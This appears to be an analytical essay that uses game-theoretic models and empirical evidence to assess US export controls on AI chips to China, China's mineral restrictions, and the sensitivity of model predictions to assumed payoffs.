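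Suppose a country earns 10 with the power's technology. Its own alternative is worth 6 if the country develops it and 4 if it doesn't. If the country relies on the power, the power takes 6 and leaves the country with 4. The country does better by cutting itself off and earning 6, and the power then gets nothing. If the power could commit to taking only 20 percent, the country would keep 8 and stay, and the power would get 2. The country would stay for any share below 40 percent.

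In the paper's basic model, which concerns financial services, every country cuts itself off completely unless the power commits to restraint. Both sides are better off if the power commits to taking a small enough share. The general model's result is less extreme, but countries still tend to move away from what the power controls, and each ignores the harm this does to the others.

The power faces the same difficulty as a Stackelberg leader, because once the country has neglected its alternative, the power would rather take 6 than 2. Clayton and colleagues suggest that international organizations such as the World Trade Organization can help bind a dominant power. The American order of June 2026 instead gave allies a reason to look for alternatives by cutting off allied users of two leading AI models. A rising rival may also weaken the motive for restraint. *The Great Game* conjectures that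 a power that expects to lose its influence anyway has less reason to preserve it.

Even a small alternative source of supply can greatly reduce a power's leverage over a country. If a power withdraws a share ω of the country's foreign supply, the price index for that supply rises by a factor of [1/(1 − ω)]^(1/(σ − 1)), where σ measures how easily buyers can substitute one foreign supplier for another. The table applies this formula to the values of σ that the paper uses.

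| Share the power controls | Price increase, goods (σ = 6) | Price increase, finance (σ = 1.78) |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 1.5 times | 11 times |
| 95% | 1.8 times | 47 times |

The paper gives no separate estimate for AI chips. If the most advanced chips are as hard to replace as financial services, a Chinese supplier that raised its share of a third country's market from 5 to 15 percent would remove much of Washington's leverage over that country while barely reducing Nvidia's sales.

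### Making countries choose a side

In *A Game-Theoretic Model of Superpowers Competing for a Sphere of Influence* (Kikuchi and Liu, 2023), the United States moves first and China second. Each offers a "club good", such as a development bank or payment system, and chooses how closely the good fits its own political values. Small countries join one club or neither. They benefit more from a club that is close to their values and run by a power they depend on. Members share the club's cost.

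In one example, the powers sit at opposite ends of a line, with three small countries spaced evenly between them. Without a rival, the leader would place its club a quarter of the way along and get a payoff of 1/2. If it did that with a rival, the follower could place a club in the middle and attract all three countries. The leader therefore takes the middle itself, which reduces its payoff to 1/4 but makes the follower give up.

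The leader can keep the follower out only when small countries' dependence on the two powers falls within a certain range. No club forms below that range, and two form above it. For 50 small countries of equal size, the paper's formulas imply a range of about 0.04 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Kikuchi and Liu measure dependence by the ratio of world trade to GDP, which was between 0.54 and 0.59, so moving first may give Washington little power to deter.

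They also simulate the choices of 145 countries from 2006 to 2019, measuring political values by democracy scores and size by GDP. When countries depend equally on both powers, the American club has more members in every year except 2006 and 2007. When dependence reflects each country's trade with the two powers, China's club overtakes the American one in number of members in 2017, although their combined GDP is much smaller. Part of China's rise comes from gaps in the data. Many countries lacked figures for trade with China before 2015, and the simulation treats a country with only American trade figures as wholly dependent on the United States.

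Projections to 2100 depend just as much on the measure of dependence. China's club never overtakes the American one under equal dependence, but under trade-based dependence its total GDP, including China's own, passes the American club's in 2045. These projections change only GDP and hold trade patterns and democracy scores at their 2019 values, so they are better read as a test of the model than as a forecast.

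### Omissions that could change the prediction

In the sphere-of-influence model, countries cannot join both clubs. Kikuchi and Liu acknowledge that the leader would lose its advantage if they could. A country can use American chips and Chinese models at the same time, so for AI, allowing countries to join both clubs could well reverse the prediction that a leader keeps its rival out. *The Great Game* is the better starting point because its boundary countries buy from both powers.

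The main thing *The Great Game* leaves out is military security. The powers in its model value consumption and what they can extract from others, so they accommodate each other when their products are separable. If a chip restriction cost the United States 5 in sales but brought a security gain of 6, Washington would impose it even at *K* = 0. Adding security to the model could therefore change a prediction of accommodation to one of restriction, but would only strengthen an existing prediction of containment.

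Bargaining between the powers could have the opposite effect, since side payments give them less reason to contain each other. Containment could also become unprofitable if third countries can invest in their own alternatives, or China in replacing American chips, and pressure speeds up that investment. Letting one power set its export wedge first seems more likely to change the height of the wedges than the regime.

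Third countries in the model are also so small that a power loses nothing by cutting one off. This doesn't describe South Korea well, because its chip industry is large. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that Korea uses delay and ambiguity to make coercing it more burdensome and accommodating it more valuable. If Washington would lose more by cutting Korea off than it would gain from Korea's compliance, its threat isn't credible and the demand fails. Containment could then still work against small buyers but fail where it needs a major supplier's help.

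A power can sometimes get around such a government by pressuring its companies instead. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion*, point out that firms give less weight than their governments do to how giving in affects the whole economy. A chipmaker asked to stop selling to China considers its own losses, not its country's growing dependence on the United States. *The Great Game* includes only demands on governments, so it may underestimate how much help Washington can get.

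## Testing how far the answer depends on the payoffs

Nobody has measured the payoffs behind these predictions, so a modeler needs to know how wrong they could be before the answer changes. A reasonable test has three steps:

1. find the changes to a single payoff that alter the equilibrium,
2. vary several payoffs together, and
3. let each power be unsure of the other's payoffs.

(Numerical examples in this section are illustrative unless the text names a source.)

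### Changing one payoff at a time

In Löchel and Tang's payoff table for technology, the United States restricts whatever China does, and China matches the US choice, so the only equilibrium is mutual restriction. For each of the eight payoffs, the table below gives the value at which the equilibrium changes if the other seven stay the same.

| Payoff | Published value | Threshold | Equilibrium past the threshold |
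|---|---|---|---|
| US, neither restricts | 5 | Above 6 | Neither restricts, or both |
| US, only the US restricts | 6 | Below 5 | Neither restricts, or both |
| US, only China restricts | −10 | Above −3 | None without randomizing |
| US, both restrict | −3 | Below −10 | None without randomizing |
| China, neither restricts | 10 | None | Both restrict |
| China, only China restricts | 6 | None | Both restrict |
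| China, only the US restricts | −10 | Above −3 | US alone restricts |
| China, both restrict | −3 | Below −10 | US alone restricts |

If the United States valued mutual openness above 6, it would no longer want to restrict when China stayed open. Mutual openness would become a second equilibrium, and the game would be a stag hunt. If the United States lost more than 10 from mutual restriction, it would rather stay open when China restricted. China would still want to match the US choice, so only a mixed equilibrium would remain. With a loss of 12, for example, the United States would restrict 36 percent of the time and China 33 percent, so both would restrict at once only about 12 percent of the time.

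If the payoffs only rank the outcomes, the distances to the first threshold (1) and the second (7) don't show which change is more plausible. Crossing either threshold swaps two neighboring outcomes in the American ranking, and the modeler has to judge how plausible each swap is.

The thresholds also differ between games. China's payoff from mutual openness doesn't affect the simultaneous equilibrium. If the United States leads, however, openness depends on China matching it, so the outcome would change to mutual restriction if that payoff fell below 6.

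Instead of a single prediction, a paper can report the thresholds at which its prediction changes, so that readers can apply their own estimates. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* does this for players who either always develop AI safely or always develop it unsafely. Against a safe rival, a safe player gets 59, while an unsafe one gets 121.6, or nothing if a disaster occurs. Unsafe development by both players is therefore the only equilibrium if the risk of disaster is below about 51.5 percent. Between 51.5 and 92.1 percent, safe development by both is also an equilibrium, and above 92.1 percent it is the only one.

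### Changing several payoffs together

Changing one payoff at a time can miss the effect of changing several together. Suppose the United States values mutual openness at 5.6 instead of 5, and restricting alone at 5.5 instead of 6. Neither change by itself makes mutual openness an equilibrium, but together they do, because 5.6 exceeds 5.5.

Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2019) calculate in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* that changing ten uncertain inputs one at a time leaves more than 99.75 percent of the possible combinations unexplored. The same calculation gives more than 98 percent for the eight payoffs of a two-move game. Saltelli and colleagues also found that 42 percent of the highly cited papers they reviewed failed to explore their inputs properly.

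A simple test is to vary all eight payoffs in the technology table at random and independently, by up to 2 in either direction, with every value in the range equally likely. China matches the American choice in every draw, because its payoffs are too far apart for changes of this size to reverse its replies. The United States prefers to restrict when China stays open, but that preference reverses in 9 draws out of 32, or 28 percent. Mutual restriction is therefore an equilibrium in every draw, but it is the sole equilibrium in only 72 percent of them.

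So one part of a prediction can be robust while another is fragile. *From Rules to Nash Equilibria* (2026) gives a more extreme example from a competitive card game. It resampled the estimated win rates between decks 10,000 times and re-solved the game each time. The exact set of decks in the equilibrium recurred in only 2.1 percent of the runs, but each of the three core decks appeared in more than 96 percent.

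Randomly varying the published payoffs doesn't reveal mistakes in how the modeler built them. When the United States leads in the technology game, it chooses openness in every draw above. But the correction suggested earlier, which counts the harm from American controls only where those controls exist, lowers China's payoff from mutual openness from 10 to 5. None of the draws goes that low, and at 5 China always restricts.

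A model's structure can also rule out some results in advance. In an appendix, Abraham and colleagues set aside the game of chicken because their model produces it only under conditions they consider unrealistic, such as a cautious country being more likely to finish first. But the earlier example, where a second accelerating country adds to the danger, produced chicken with ordinary values. Varying the numbers in Abraham and colleagues' model would never reveal this, because no number in it represents that added danger.

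### Drawing payoffs from scratch

A modeler who doesn't trust any published payoff table can draw the payoffs at random. For example, the modeler can draw *d*, the gain from restricting an open rival, and *e*, the extra effect when both restrict, independently and uniformly from −2 to 2 for each power. The modeler can leave out the harm *h* because it doesn't affect the simultaneous equilibrium.

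A power always restricts if *d* and *d* + *e* are both positive. *d* is positive in half of draws. For a given positive *d*, *d* + *e* is positive with probability (2 + *d*)/4, which averages 3/4. A power therefore always restricts in 3/8 of draws and does the opposite of its rival in 1/8. By symmetry, it never restricts in 3/8 and matches its rival in 1/8.

The shares for pairs of powers follow from these:

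- Mutual restriction is the only equilibrium if both powers always restrict, or if one always restricts and the other matches. The probability is (3/8)² + 2(3/8)(1/8) = 15/64, or about 23 percent.
- Mutual openness is the only equilibrium in another 15/64, by the same calculation with "never" in place of "always".
- A single equilibrium in which only one power restricts occurs in 30/64, or about 47 percent. This happens when the two powers have different reply patterns and neither matches.
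- The remaining 4/64 have two equilibria, or none without randomizing.

These percentages describe the chosen ranges and are not forecasts. Other ranges that someone could defend give very different shares.

| Range of *d* | Range of *e* | Only mutual restriction | Only mutual openness | One power restricts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 to 2 | −2 to 2 | 23% | 23% | 47% |
| −1 to 3 | −2 to 2 | 51% | 5% | 39% |
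| −2 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 50% | 19% | 25% |
| −2 to 2 | −2 to 0 | 6% | 25% | 63% |

The large share of one-sided outcomes comes partly from drawing the two powers' payoffs separately. If both powers always had the same payoffs, a one-sided outcome could never be the only equilibrium, and the share for mutual restriction in the first row would rise to 37.5 percent.

The exercise is more useful for deciding what to study. In the last two rows, changing only the sign of *e* lowers the share for mutual restriction from 50 percent to 6 percent. Evidence on whether a second restriction mostly relieves political pressure or adds to the damage would therefore narrow the answer considerably.

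### When the leader doesn't know its rival

So far only the modeler has been unsure, while the powers have known each other's payoffs. Now suppose that the United States commits first and doesn't know whether China matches or always restricts. Let *p* be the probability that China matches. With the American payoffs from the technology table, the averages are

- from staying open: 5*p* − 10(1 − *p*)
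- from restricting: −3, since either kind of China restricts in return

Openness is worth trying if *p* is greater than 7/15, or about 47 percent. The two kinds of China differ in whether they prefer mutual openness to restricting alone, which is the preference the disputed payoff of 10 was meant to represent.

The 47 percent depends on the size of payoffs that Löchel and Tang call arbitrary. If being restricted alone were worth −100 instead of −10, the American ranking of outcomes would be the same, but Washington would have to be more than 92 percent sure.

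In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) argues that states can trust more easily if they can survive being cheated, because they can wait to see what the other side does. If a stockpile of minerals raised the American payoff for being restricted alone from −10 to −5 and nothing else changed, the required confidence would fall to 20 percent.

But a large stockpile would also reduce the harm to Washington when both powers restrict. If it raised that payoff by 5 too, from −3 to 2, the required confidence would rise to 70 percent, because Washington would have less to fear from a breakdown. Jervis thinks conditions are best for cooperation when being exploited does a state little harm but a lasting breakdown does it a lot. A stockpile that lasts a few months comes closer to creating those conditions than one that lasts for years.

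### How two willing powers can end up restricting

Two powers that would each match the other's choice can still both restrict if each is unsure that the other would match. In the stag hunt with *d* = −1, *h* = 5 and *e* = 3, restricting is better if the rival is more than one-third likely to restrict. If each power thinks there is more than a one-third chance that its rival always restricts, mutual restriction is the only equilibrium. Both would prefer mutual openness, and both would have stayed open if each had known that the other preferred it too.

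*Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) derives this cutoff for a general version of the game. It distinguishes mistrust (doubt about the rival's preferences or capabilities) from misperception (misreading the rival's actions). Jervis often uses "misperception" for both.

A government may restrict simply because it believes its rival mistrusts it. Suppose Washington thinks there is only a 10 percent chance that Beijing always restricts, but knows that Beijing thinks there is a 40 percent chance that Washington does. Beijing will then restrict to protect itself, and Washington, expecting this, will restrict too.

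Jervis explains how such beliefs can arise. A government that regards its own measures as defensive may assume that its rival sees them the same way, and so take any countermeasure as proof of hostility. At a Senate hearing in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson applied this reasoning to the NATO treaty, suggesting that only a country with a guilty conscience would feel threatened by it. An American official who sees chip controls as purely defensive could likewise conclude from China's rare-earth licenses that China would impose restrictions no matter what the United States did. Chinese officials could make the same mistake about the United States.

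Leaders can also make the opposite error. Jervis writes that British leaders in the 1930s treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of their views on how the First World War began. Assuming that a rival would match is therefore no safer, in general, than assuming it would always restrict.

Mistrust does less damage when the countries move in sequence. With the same stag hunt payoffs, the formula of Acemoglu and Wolitzky implies that a leader stays open as long as it thinks the chance that its rival always restricts is below 60 percent. When both move at once, the limit is one-third. The leader has less to gain from restricting first because the follower would certainly restrict in return. If the follower mistakes openness for restriction 10 percent of the time, the leader's limit falls to 56 percent. If it does so 40 percent of the time, the limit falls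 to one-third, the same as when both move at once.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky also study a repeated version in which the players take turns going first and care only about the current round. If each player learns when the other has misread its move, two players who would prefer peace eventually trust each other. If misreadings stay private, a few early ones can lead to permanent conflict between the same two players, because neither can tell whether the other's hostile move was aggression or a response to something it thought it saw. This gives a government a reason to state exactly which foreign measure it is responding to, so that the other side has a chance to correct a mistake.

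### Common modeling errors

The most basic error is choosing payoffs to produce an outcome the modeler already knows. Löchel and Tang come close to this when they discuss an arms race. They observe that if one country builds up its military, the other will probably follow. They then set the payoff from mutual buildup at −1 for each country, explaining that the payoffs are "designed to reflect these real-world dynamics", and conclude that an arms race is the most plausible outcome. That the result matches real events doesn't support the model, because they based the payoffs on those events. It is better to set the payoffs from separate evidence, such as lost sales or the size of stockpiles, before looking at what the governments did.

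Inferring payoffs from behavior has a further limit. Hausman (2015) argues in *Taking the Prisoner's Dilemma seriously* that behavior cannot define preferences. In a prisoner's dilemma, for instance, each player prefers the outcomes in which the other cooperates, but neither can choose what the other does. In a game of restrictions, *h* is the strength of that preference. A power's choices in the simultaneous-move game don't reveal how large *h* is, so an observer can't use them to tell a prisoner's dilemma from deadlock.

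Modelers may therefore assume a dilemma too quickly. In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, Oye (1985) passes on the political scientist Harrison Wagner's warning that someone who observes conflict should consider deadlock before asking why the two sides failed to realize a shared interest.

Averaging ordinal payoffs is also a mistake. A table that only ranks the outcomes can't be used to calculate a mixed-equilibrium probability, a required level of confidence or a threshold for the discount factor.

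Double counting is easy to miss because each item sounds reasonable alone. Suppose a chip ban brings the United States a security gain of 3 and costs it 2 in lost sales, so that *d* = 1. An analyst then subtracts another 2 for the research those sales would have funded, even though the lost sales already include that money. This makes *d* = −1, and if *e* is zero, the United States in the model switches from always restricting to never restricting. Only the benefits the research would have brought to others are a separate loss.

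Leaving out an outcome can bias the analysis as much as a wrong number. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memo on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memo compared three cases: only Britain builds, only Russia builds, and both build. It favored building but never mentioned the fourth case, in which neither builds. Tan's race model similarly omits the case in which neither country deploys AGI.

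Varying only one payoff doesn't show that a result is robust. In the technology table, the American payoff from mutual restriction could take any value from −1 to −9 without changing the equilibrium, but raising the American payoff from mutual openness by slightly more than 1 adds a second equilibrium.

### What a simple model can still do

These problems are less serious when a simple model is used to compare strategies or cases rather than to forecast. Abraham and colleagues say they aim to give policymakers a "mathematically neutral" way to compare strategies and to separate the dangers of the technology itself from those that come from incentives. Roussel and colleagues add that extra detail can make a model harder to understand and less widely applicable. Oye argues that reducing problems to their payoffs makes it easier to compare cases as different as arms races and trade wars.

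This is a good defense of simplicity, but "neutral" is too strong. The assumption that a second accelerating country adds no danger favors some games over others even before anyone assigns payoff values. Its advantage is that it is explicit, so a critic can change it and work out what follows.

Likewise, Löchel and Tang's table shows that changing just one American payoff would turn the game into a stag hunt, which is how Babic and Wong see the technology rivalry.

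## Comparing the models with evidence

Which of these models fits the rivalry depends largely on how much a country loses in sales when it restricts technology, how much capability it denies its rival, and how fast the rival finds a replacement. The clearest evidence comes from a 2007 US rule, which predates the contest over AI chips but allows a comparison that is very hard to make for the controls since 2022.

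### The 2007 controls on China

In June 2007 BIS issued what became known as the China Military Catch-All Rule. It required American exporters of certain dual-use products to get a license if they knew, or should have known, that the products were for military use in China. Many exporters could not work out their Chinese customers' ties to the military and avoided any sale that might put them at legal risk.

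*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines how Chinese firms responded to US export controls. Chinese companies were already increasing their research, so a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute too much of the increase to the controls. The study therefore uses the changes BIS made to its draft control list. The July 2006 draft covered 77 categories of physical goods. After reviewing their military usefulness, the extent of American exports and whether other countries sold them, BIS dropped 18 categories and kept 59. The study compares firms that had imported any of the 59 before 2007 with firms that had imported some of the 18 but none of the 59.

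The baseline sample covers 10,382 firms from 2000 to 2013, excluding 2010, when the data were poor. The estimates use difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change among comparison firms from the change among affected firms. They also adjust for conditions in each county and year, and for how fast each firm had been growing and innovating before 2007.

| Outcome for affected firms | Change relative to comparison firms |
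|---|---|
| Controlled goods imported from the US, by value | −89.5% |
| Controlled goods imported from all countries, by value | −55.4% |
| R&D spending | +49.1% |
| All patent applications | +41.3% |
| Patent applications related to the controlled goods | +65.1% |
| Sales | −3.4% |

The controls clearly reduced Chinese firms' access to the controlled goods. In the main analysis, imports of these goods from other countries also fell, so foreign suppliers did not fill the gap. But the affected firms also did more research, and private companies drove the increase. Copying is unlikely to explain the increase, because the number of patent applications that China's patent office later granted also rose, and Chinese law bars patents on technology already known abroad.

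Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods also responded. Their related patent applications rose by 361 percent, but from a very low base. The increase was 0.07 applications per supplier per year, or about 90 a year across the 1,321 affected suppliers. Liu and colleagues had to identify these suppliers from 2014 tax invoices, so any that had gone out of business by then are missing, which may exaggerate the response.

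The R&D result is less secure than the import result. When the researchers matched each affected firm with a very similar comparison firm, the increase in R&D spending was no longer statistically significant, although patenting still rose and imports still fell. The researchers also calculated the percentage changes in imports, R&D and patents using the inverse hyperbolic sine, a transformation whose results can depend on the units used when many firms report zero. The changes in probability avoid that problem and look more modest. Affected firms became 18.2 percentage points less likely to import controlled goods from the United States and 3.6 points more likely to do any R&D.

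China's own plans could also explain the difference. Both groups of firms were subject to the same national policies, which removes much of this concern. But BIS tended to keep the goods that mattered most to the military on its control list, and in early 2006 the Chinese government had launched a fifteen-year science plan promoting "indigenous innovation". If that plan favored the same goods, the affected firms would have done more research even without the controls. The two groups' innovation did not diverge before 2007, but the plan was only a year old by then, so this is limited evidence against that explanation.

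### How far this carries over to AI chips

The 2007 study supports the strictness model's assumption that controls cause investment in self-sufficiency. It doesn't give a value for *r*, the number that links strictness to the share of the technology China replaces, because R&D and patents measure attempts at replacement, and a company can double its research budget and still fail to make a competitive chip. Liu and colleagues also leave open whether the extra innovation lasted or made firms much more productive.

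The response could be stronger for AI chips. The controls since 2022 cover civilian as well as military buyers, so more companies have a reason to look for substitutes. Firms that had filed patents before 2007 increased their patenting more than other firms, and China's large technology companies also have plenty of experience with patents.

The effect could also be weaker now, because the United States restricts the machines for making advanced chips as well as the chips, and because companies like Huawei were already investing heavily before 2022, which leaves less room for a 49 percent increase. The direction of the 2007 result probably applies to AI chips, but there is no good reason to use its percentages in a model of them.

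### Sales lost

Export controls hurt the companies that have to obey them. A study by Crosignani and others, cited by Liu and colleagues, found that American suppliers affected by export controls lost stock-market value, bank lending, profits and jobs. The best-known figure for AI chips is the $8 billion Nvidia expected to lose in one quarter of 2025.

The figures for 2026 make the cost of a ban harder to estimate. Nvidia's US-licensed sales to China were only $2.4 billion in the third quarter because Beijing imposed its own limits. If Beijing was never going to admit more than 200,000 H200s to the mainland, an American ban on those sales would have cost Nvidia at most about $6 billion in total, assuming $30,000 per chip. An analyst who uses Nvidia's earlier Chinese revenue as the cost of a ban today would therefore set the American *d* too low.

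But Beijing might not have imposed those limits if Washington had never restricted chips. In that case, the lost sales are a delayed cost of the earlier controls and should count against the 2022 decision, though no longer against a ban in 2026. The strictness model includes such costs in *W*, the American loss from Chinese self-sufficiency.

American companies can also sell weaker chips to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export rules, at a combined list price above $35 billion. These cards may not be delivered, and Beijing could block them too. Still, the orders show how much a model of a ban on the best chips can overstate American companies' losses if it leaves out sales of weaker ones.

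### Capability denied

Unofficial prices give some idea of how scarce the chips are in China. By the end of October 2026, sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to one of AsiaOne's sources. Buyers would be unlikely to pay that much if Chinese chips could do the same work.

The price tripled during a year in which Washington loosened its policy on this chip, so American controls should not get credit for the whole increase. Growing demand for AI and Beijing's import limits are likelier causes. Sellers wanted more than 20 million yuan for a server with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which Washington still bans, and that price is better evidence of the controls' effect.

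Washington most wants to keep chips from military users, and it hasn't fully succeeded. AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026) describes a purchase in October by a university with deep ties to the People's Liberation Army. One purchase is little evidence of the scale of such leaks. But the security gain in *d* depends on what the military can get, and a few thousand smuggled chips could matter far more to the military than to the commercial market.

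Denying China chips is also different from denying it AI. Chinese developers kept their models within months of the American leaders while using export-compliant hardware. They might have been level or ahead with better chips, but nobody can observe what would have happened.

### Did the controls speed up self-sufficiency?

The argument that controls work requires only that China have less computing power, in the years that matter, than it would have had without them, even if Chinese innovation continues. The 2007 study supports this argument because imports fell sharply and firms did not replace them from abroad. The 3 million graphics cards also support it, because four years after the chip controls began, China's largest technology companies still wanted to spend tens of billions of dollars on Nvidia products that Washington had judged weak enough to export. AsiaOne reports that Chinese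 alternatives do not yet match some capabilities of the H200, which is no longer Nvidia's newest chip.

The argument that controls backfire mostly concerns their later effects. Companies that lose a supplier do more research, as they did after 2007, and domestic chipmakers gain customers who would once have bought American chips. By August 2026 James thought the H200 had come too late for Nvidia because Chinese-made chips had cornered the Chinese market. Beijing has told companies to prefer Chinese processors for inference (running finished models) while allowing some H200s for training. This suggests that Chinese chips are much further along in replacing American ones for inference than for training, so a single number for China's self-sufficiency would hide that difference.

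The evidence for software is similar. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* tracks how often developers on the code-sharing site GitHub copied projects related to language models to work on them. Around major American policy events, the weekly number of copies per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for American ones. After the 2022 controls, Chinese research also shifted toward techniques that need less computing power.

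These are associations, and some of the shift would have happened anyway. Chinese policy encouraged open innovation as early as 2015, and the two five-year plans covering 2016 to 2025 made technological self-reliance a priority. AI also became cheaper worldwide. The cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. China's plans don't explain why its developers responded so much more than American developers around the policy events, but a popular model release in the same weeks might.

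China's import limits on H200s raise the same problem. China had wanted self-sufficiency for years before 2022 and still let its companies buy Nvidia's best chips, so the US controls may have changed Beijing's mind, or Beijing may have waited until Chinese chips were good enough to be worth protecting.

The evidence is fairly strong that controls increased Chinese effort, but weaker that they brought independence closer. The two cases are compatible, because a control can deprive China of computing power for several years and still leave the United States with a stronger competitor later.

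### What mutual restriction can't reveal

Mutual restriction fits a prisoner's dilemma, a deadlock and the worse equilibrium of a stag hunt equally well. The three games lead to different predictions about what happens once one country loosens its restrictions.

| Game | If the US alone loosens | If the two can agree to loosen together |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | China keeps restricting | Both want the deal, but each is tempted to cheat |
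| Deadlock | China keeps restricting | Both refuse |
| Stag hunt | China loosens too | Both want the deal and keep it |

The stag hunt row assumes that China notices the American move and expects it to last. Repeated play makes a stag hunt harder to distinguish from a prisoner's dilemma, because two powers playing tit-for-tat in a prisoner's dilemma match each other's moves just as they would in a stag hunt. Telling the two games apart requires observing what a power does when it can tighten restrictions without prompt retaliation, since it would gain by tightening in a prisoner's dilemma but lose in a stag hunt.

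### How China responded to looser chip controls

Washington eased restrictions on chip sales to China twice, for the H20 in July 2025 and for the H200 in January 2026. Beijing was unenthusiastic both times. About two weeks after the H20 decision, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) found in July that Washington had licensed more H200 buyers but that deliveries were negligible. ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s by mid-August, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). By November, about 600,000 were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong, and AsiaOne put deliveries to several major companies at about 10,000 each.

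China's response to the H200 decision should show up in its mineral exports rather than its import limits, which look like closing in response to US opening but do not restrict the United States. Beijing neither tightened nor loosened its mineral export controls after the decision. However, it had already made its main suspensions of those controls in November 2025, so it would have had little left to reopen even if it always matched US moves. It kept its ban on exports to American military users throughout, which is some evidence that it would restrict that trade whatever Washington did.

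The import limits fit the strictness model better, since a rival with its own factories has little reason to become dependent again. They are also evidence against a simple stag hunt over chips, in which American openness should have been enough to restore the trade.

Chinese companies and the Chinese government evidently have different payoffs. Companies were willing to pay triple for H200 servers, so going without them must hurt those companies, but the government turned the same chips away. If *h* is the harm that Beijing perceives from losing access to chips, it may be small for the H200, in which case neither threatening to ban H200 sales nor offering to allow them gives Washington much leverage.

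Beijing may lose more from a limit on renting chips abroad than from a ban on importing them. It required companies to keep most of their licensed H200s outside the mainland, where the companies could use the computing power without displacing Chinese chips at home. The American rule of November 2026 on remote access threatens that arrangement. China's Commerce Ministry responded within a day, and Global Times quotes its complaint that the measure departs from the "important consensus" between the two presidents. On this reading, a modeler should give the rental limit and the import ban different values of *h*.

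Nvidia has stopped shipping H200 chips to China, so future H200 sales will be a poor guide to Beijing's preferences. The company's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Deccan Chronicle quotes its chair, Harvey Jones, saying that "national security dynamics" are changing the company's market, which could refer to either government.

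### What each side did during the truce

The renewals of November 2026 are stronger evidence against deadlock than the original truce was. By then each government had gone a year without its newest restrictions, and either could have let its suspension expire without breaking a promise. Both renewed, though for only two months. Because the renewals were part of a negotiated arrangement, they don't show how either government would have responded to a free choice by the other.

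The following two weeks provide a less coordinated test.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Consistent with matching? |
|---|---|---|
| November 9 | Both extend their suspensions to January 10 | Yes, for both |
| November 16 | The US files its rule on remote access | No, since China had just extended |
| November 17 | China threatens countermeasures | Yes, as a warning |
| November 24 | China extends its suspension on gallium and related minerals | No, or not yet |

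The American move fits a power that always restricts, at least on rented chips. In a stag hunt, Washington would have lost by tightening while China kept its minerals available. An American official could argue that China was never fully open, since it kept its older rare-earth licenses and its military ban. If Washington saw China as still restricting, a power that matches its rival's moves could have done the same.

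China's decision of November 24 is more surprising. Its suspension was about to expire, so it could have retaliated by letting that happen. A year earlier, it had answered the Affiliates Rule by greatly expanding its rare-earth controls. If the American provocations were equivalent, no fixed pattern of reply fits both responses.

They may not have been. Existing data centers have until about February 17, 2027, to obtain licenses under the new rule, so most of the harm to Chinese companies had yet to occur. A two-month extension let Beijing wait while keeping its threat. China may also have come to prefer tolerating an American restriction to having both sides restrict, which would make *d* + *e* negative. Retaliation risked disrupting a tariff deal in progress, so China had more to lose from it than in October 2025. The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in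 US trade war* (2026) interprets the extension as an effort to avoid escalation after the summit. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute quoted by Global Times, calls it a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility".

Mineral controls also encourage replacement, which is a further reason for restraint. Liu and colleagues cite research by Alfaro and others on China's 2010 cuts to its rare-earth export quotas, which spurred innovation and new sources of supply in other countries. Beijing faces the same trade-off with gallium as Washington does with chips. If it thinks American buyers would respond to another cutoff by financing mines and refineries elsewhere, it has reason to keep exporting the minerals whatever Washington does about data centers.

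### Where domestic politics explains as much

The United States both loosened and tightened its restrictions during 2026, and domestic pressures can explain each change. The January decision on the H200 looks like a response to China because it followed a summit with Xi, but it also followed months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. Huang resigned the week before BIS issued the remote-access rule. He was under scrutiny for his ties to a Chinese executive who had run Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

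Congress was also pushing for tighter restrictions. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), the House had already passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and senators had proposed reviewing chip licenses themselves. Under that pressure, the US government might have tightened controls regardless of what China was doing with its minerals. To a modeler, the United States then looks like a player that always restricts, though a new majority or a new scandal could quickly change its behavior.

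Fear of China's reply may also have played a part. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, accused the Commerce Department of acting late against Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, the prospect of retaliation delayed an American restriction, as repeated-game models predict and the one-shot model does not. That prospect then stopped being enough to prevent the restriction, perhaps because the Treasury and the National Security Council took over the decision from Commerce.

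Beijing's import limits likewise benefit a domestic group, Chinese chipmakers, whether or not the limits improve China's position against the United States. China's restraint in November may have had as much to do with American politics as with minerals. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero thinks officials in Beijing blamed the new rule on one faction in Washington. If so, retaliating could have lost them Trump's goodwill without hurting the people responsible.

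The suspensions on both sides run out in January, which will be a better test of whether China matches US restrictions. If Washington renews its suspension but keeps the remote-access rule, and Beijing then lets its own suspensions lapse, Beijing's restraint in November was probably just a delay. If Beijing instead renews them again, that would suggest it prefers to tolerate restrictions on rented chips, at least while it has a tariff deal to protect.
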